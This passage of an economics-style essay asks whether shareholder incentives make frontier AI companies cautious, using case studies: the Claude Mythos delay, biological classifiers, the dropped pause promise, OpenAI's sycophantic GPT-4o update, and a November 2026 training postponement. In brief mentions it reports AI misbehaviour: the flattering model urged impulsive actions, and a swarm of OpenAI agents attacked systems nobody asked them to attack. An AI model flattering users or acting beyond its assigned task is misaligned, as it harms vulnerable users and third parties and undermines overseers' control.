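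Both sides are probably right about different decisions, because investors see the cost of a delay much more easily than its benefit. Suppose Anthropic delays a model for a month, which costs it $2 billion in profit but lowers the chance of a $300 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The delay saves $3 billion on average, so fully informed shareholders would support it. But the next quarterly report will show the lost profit, while nobody outside the company can see that an accident has become less likely. Until an accident happens, the share price may therefore fall after good decisions and rise after bad ones.

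The share price is also a very noisy signal. The 8.5% fall on the second day of trading took about $150 billion off Anthropic's value, 50 times what the delay in the example would save. With movements that large, it is usually impossible to tell from the price what investors think of a single safety decision.

Since shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, a falling share price doesn't directly threaten the founders' control. It would still make new funding more expensive and reduce the value of employees' shares.

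### Founders and employees as owners

Anthropic's staff may be the owners whose payoffs matter most. After the listing, each co-founder had a stake worth more than $20 billion, and the company's 5,300 employees held an estimated $232 billion, according to NPR. That is an average of about $44 million each, though the typical employee probably has much less. Employees also hold Class E shares, which have no financial value but let them vote on limited matters. They can also threaten to quit, as OpenAI employees did when they helped bring Altman back.

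Employees with most of their wealth in one company have a strong reason to avoid its ruin. An investor who scores outcomes by their square root, as in the earlier example, and has everything in the steady company would accept a 10% chance of ruin only if success raised the company's value by at least 23.5%. After selling a tenth of the shares and keeping the cash, the same investor would need a gain of only 17.5%. Anthropic allowed employees other than the founders to sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading. By letting them cash out some shares, the listing may have made them slightly more willing to take risks with the rest.

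Large fortunes may also affect staff in ways this calculation leaves out. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told NPR that so many new multimillionaires would "raise the temperature and egos and sense of stakes" at the company.

Money probably influences the founders less. A co-founder who gives away 80% of a $20 billion stake still has $4 billion, and another billion would hardly change that person's life. Their pledges could also make them less cautious about money than employees, because a second billion dollars may do a charity almost as much good as the first. A founder who thinks mainly about the donations therefore has reason to be nearly risk-neutral. The founders' decisions probably depend more on what they believe about AI, how much they want to stay ahead of rivals and how they expect people to remember them.

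## Release and safety decisions at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside shareholders can rarely overrule the people who run Anthropic and OpenAI, so those people's choices are the best guide to how much risk the companies accept. Public records cover six decisions from 2025 and 2026 in enough detail to compare them with the argument for caution. Neither company has published what any of these decisions cost, so the amounts in the calculations are hypothetical unless they come from a named valuation or a revenue report.

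### Holding back Claude Mythos

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models by February 2026. They were so good at exploiting flaws in software that the company did not release them to the public. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners, who used it to strengthen their defenses against hackers. In June, once it had better safeguards, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use.

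Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" (Constantin 2026, *I take responsibility*). Four months is a long delay for a company that depends so heavily on its newest models. Anthropic still grew, with higher revenue in the third quarter alone than in the whole first half of the year.

The argument for caution predicts a delay like this. In May, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion. If the delay cost $5 billion, risk-neutral investors should still have wanted it if it lowered the chance of ruin by more than about 0.52 percentage points. An early release might have helped criminals attack banks or power grids, and the government could then have shut the product down. Three days after Fable 5 launched with the safeguards in place, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models, including Fable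 5, and they did not return until July 1, according to an October 2026 analysis by Lawfare.

Other explanations fit as well. Anthropic was short of computing power, so it may have been unable to serve the model to all its customers in April. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) rejects the idea that the company's costly decisions were schemes, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of them.

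Anthropic was also cautious when it had far less to lose. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that the company had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. Anthropic was then worth a tiny fraction of $965 billion, so its caution evidently didn't depend on an enormous valuation.

### Biological safeguards that annoy customers

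Since May 2025, Anthropic has used extra safeguards on its strongest models to keep people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. The most important are classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic promises to keep these classifiers at least as robust as the first version, with exemptions for trusted users.

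Classifiers also block some harmless work. Amodei says Anthropic's are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against the company. He says Anthropic keeps them because trials of how much the models could help with bioweapons produced worrying results, and because it has blocked possible attempts at such misuse.

Suppose the safeguards cost Anthropic $1 billion a year in lost profit and cut by 0.1 percentage points the yearly chance of an attack that would ruin the company and do $10 trillion of damage. If Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, the safeguards save its owners $1.5 billion a year on average, so the owners should want them. If it is worth $500 billion, they save the owners only $500 million, so the owners should object. The public saves $10 billion a year in either case. A high expected value for the company can therefore lead owners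 to accept a precaution, although their reason for it is much weaker than the public's.

The more companies add safeguards like these, the fewer customers each one loses by doing so. OpenAI introduced its own biological safeguards in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent.

### The promise to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. In the original version of September 2023, Anthropic wrote that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer, *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

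Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026. It still recommends strict standards for the whole industry, but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", and its own promises now depend on its competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
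| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed those measures, and to delay until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled its usual pace, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay when several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless, which is the most dangerous situation in the race models. It does say that it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

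Anthropic's main reason for the revision is a collective action problem. If one careful company stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this has not happened yet. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The employee who led the revision had pushed for it for about a year, and argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word.

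The revision lost Anthropic some trust but no obvious revenue. It lets the company keep training when a rival is close behind, which is when a pause would hurt the company most.

Anthropic dropped the promise while its value was rising from about $60 billion in 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, which fits poorly with the argument for caution. If a bigger prize were the main influence, the promise should have become stricter. The race models explain this better, because in them a company's caution depends on how close its rivals are. OpenAI had already reserved a similar freedom in April 2025, when it wrote in its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

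The policy also makes it clearer who decides. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, judge whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case for going ahead is largely that other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

### OpenAI's flattering model

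On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. A week later, OpenAI published an unusually frank account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In it, the company acknowledged that the model had also fueled anger and urged users toward impulsive actions, which could be dangerous for those with mental health problems.

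OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It came to believe that this and other changes had weakened another signal that limited flattery. Before the launch, some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, users in a small trial liked the new version, and OpenAI had no launch test for flattery. It released the update and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI wrote that the release had been "the wrong call" and promised to treat such behavior in a model as a reason to block future launches.

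The update was available too briefly to earn much. Delaying it would probably have done OpenAI little harm, since ChatGPT already had a popular model. The damage from releasing it was mostly embarrassment, but the company could not have known that it would catch the problem so quickly.

The incentive for caution does little to prevent a mistake like this. OpenAI was valued at $300 billion at the time. If the update had a one in ten thousand chance of ruining the company, risk-neutral investors would have favored releasing it for any gain above $30 million. A model can harm thousands of vulnerable users without threatening a company of that size. OpenAI also misjudged the danger, and a company can't be careful about a risk it doesn't notice, however large its potential returns.

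### Calling for a slowdown while speeding up

In late May and early June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both warned that AI was advancing faster than regulators could handle and published papers calling for a global slowdown, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*. In the same two weeks, both released their most powerful models yet, offered free tools to attract software developers and filed confidentially to go public. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, also called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

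Stan considers the contradiction obvious. But a company in a race can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to slow down alone, like the companies in Gan's model.

The calls are weak evidence of caution for a different reason: they required almost no sacrifice. They might even have been good for business, since such warnings can attract customers and an agreed slowdown benefits whoever is ahead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a similar complaint about Amodei's later essays, which asked for a slower race while his company was winning it, preparing to go public and telling investors about a $30 trillion market.

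In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. One of his reasons was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), Altman promised within hours that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with that much access can embarrass a company, so these promises mean more than an essay, provided the companies keep them.

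### Nathan Calvin's criticism and Amodei's reply

In October 2026, someone leaked a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the draft would override too much state law and make it too hard for the government to block a dangerous model. When Anthropic defended the draft, he asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and listed nine reasons for doubt.

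Four of the nine acts Calvin listed were about speed. Anthropic was building a team to design its own chips, had made deals for $500 billion of computing power, was spending heavily on using AI to speed up AI research, and had reported that Claude now led 26% of its AI development tasks. Two were about safety rules: the loss of the promise to pause, and a separate compliance framework with no binding limits on how Anthropic uses models internally. The other three were about politics: the draft bill, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress blaming hacking incidents involving Claude on a faulty setup, a letter Anthropic later walked back. Calvin added that Anthropic's staff would have treated the same acts by OpenAI as proof of greed, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026).

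Amodei replied with nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. They included the Mythos delay, the biological safeguards, support for California's AI safety law SB 53, support for export controls, and a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control. He described Calvin's four points about speed as ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown, and defended the changes to the safety rules as necessary flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the three political matters better. He said the company must stay at the frontier to have much influence on how others behave.

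The two lists mostly don't contradict each other. Amodei's strongest examples concern whom Anthropic sells to and with what safeguards, while Calvin's concern how fast it builds. A company can release products carefully and still make enormous bets on computing and automated research. The argument for caution could explain the careful releases, since a bad one might quickly ruin the company. It explains much less about the pace of research, because holding back lowers the company's chance at the prize and the worst dangers fall largely on other people.

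Neither man estimated what his examples cost, so comparing nine examples with nine doesn't settle the question. Some safety researchers have concluded that the speed matters more. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

### A delay that the stock market liked

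On November 30, 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

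Six weeks of revenue at the third-quarter rate is about $7.8 billion. If the new model would have raised revenue by a fifth, the delay costs Anthropic roughly $1.6 billion in sales. Even if the delay reduced the value of a $1 trillion company by that much, risk-neutral investors would favor it if it lowered the chance of ruin by more than 0.16 percentage points. The delay is the kind of decision the argument predicts for a company like Anthropic.

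Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, adding at least $70 billion to the value of a company worth over $1 trillion. Roberto Tallarita had expected investors to oppose safety measures that hurt profits. One morning's trading is weak evidence against him, since there were rumors that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors may have bought shares because of the rumors, or because they saw the company's ability to wait as a sign of strength.

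In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. He would like a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic itself will try waiting 14 days. The race models would predict this gap between the law he wants and what Anthropic will try on its own.

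### Comparison with Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, comes closest to being a frontier developer with steady returns. Its parent, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. Alphabet's shareholders could lose their entire investment in AI models and still own one of the most profitable businesses in the world.

For a while, Google looked more careful than its rivals, the opposite of what should happen if a wide spread of returns makes companies careful. It had a capable chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 but kept it from the public. CNBC reported that December that Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, had told employees that the company had much more "reputational risk" than a start-up and so had to move more conservatively.

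Google's caution weakened once ChatGPT became popular. In February 2023 it announced a chatbot called Bard, whose first advertisement contained a factual error. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google had held back because it had a valuable business to protect, and it hurried when a rival threatened that business. Expected value and competition could explain both reactions without a wide spread of returns.

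Google's later record resembles its rivals'. In March 2025 it released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, its strongest model at the time, and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. Google DeepMind wrote in its Frontier Safety Framework, revised that February, that its adoption of the framework's safety measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both made some of their precautions depend on competitors. Similar rules at companies with such different finances suggest that competition influences these rules more than the spread of returns does.

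This comparison is weak because it involves only three companies, and Alphabet differs from the other two in much more than its spread of returns. Alphabet is worth trillions of dollars, so it has a higher expected value as well as steadier profits. Regulators were already watching it closely because of its search and advertising businesses. It can release a new model to billions of existing users, so being first matters less. It also owns part of Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it gains when that rival does well.

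The two companies' leaders also have different aims. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they thought it took safety too lightly, and they recruited many people who agreed. Those people might have delayed Mythos even if Anthropic's profits had been modest and predictable. Each company's position in the race also kept changing. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had a lead of several months and could give up part of it, but it could not have done so a year later if a rival had caught up.

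Outsiders also see an unrepresentative sample of decisions, because a company has much more reason to announce a delay that makes it look responsible than to announce that it shortened a test. The OpenAI update is well known because users noticed the flattery within days. Similar mistakes with less visible results may never have become public.

The Mythos delay and the November postponement show that a company can be cautious while its potential upside is huge. The end of the promise to pause shows that the same company can loosen its rules while that upside is growing. These cases cannot show whether the upside caused the caution, because nobody can observe an Anthropic with the same leaders, rivals and expected value but steadier returns.
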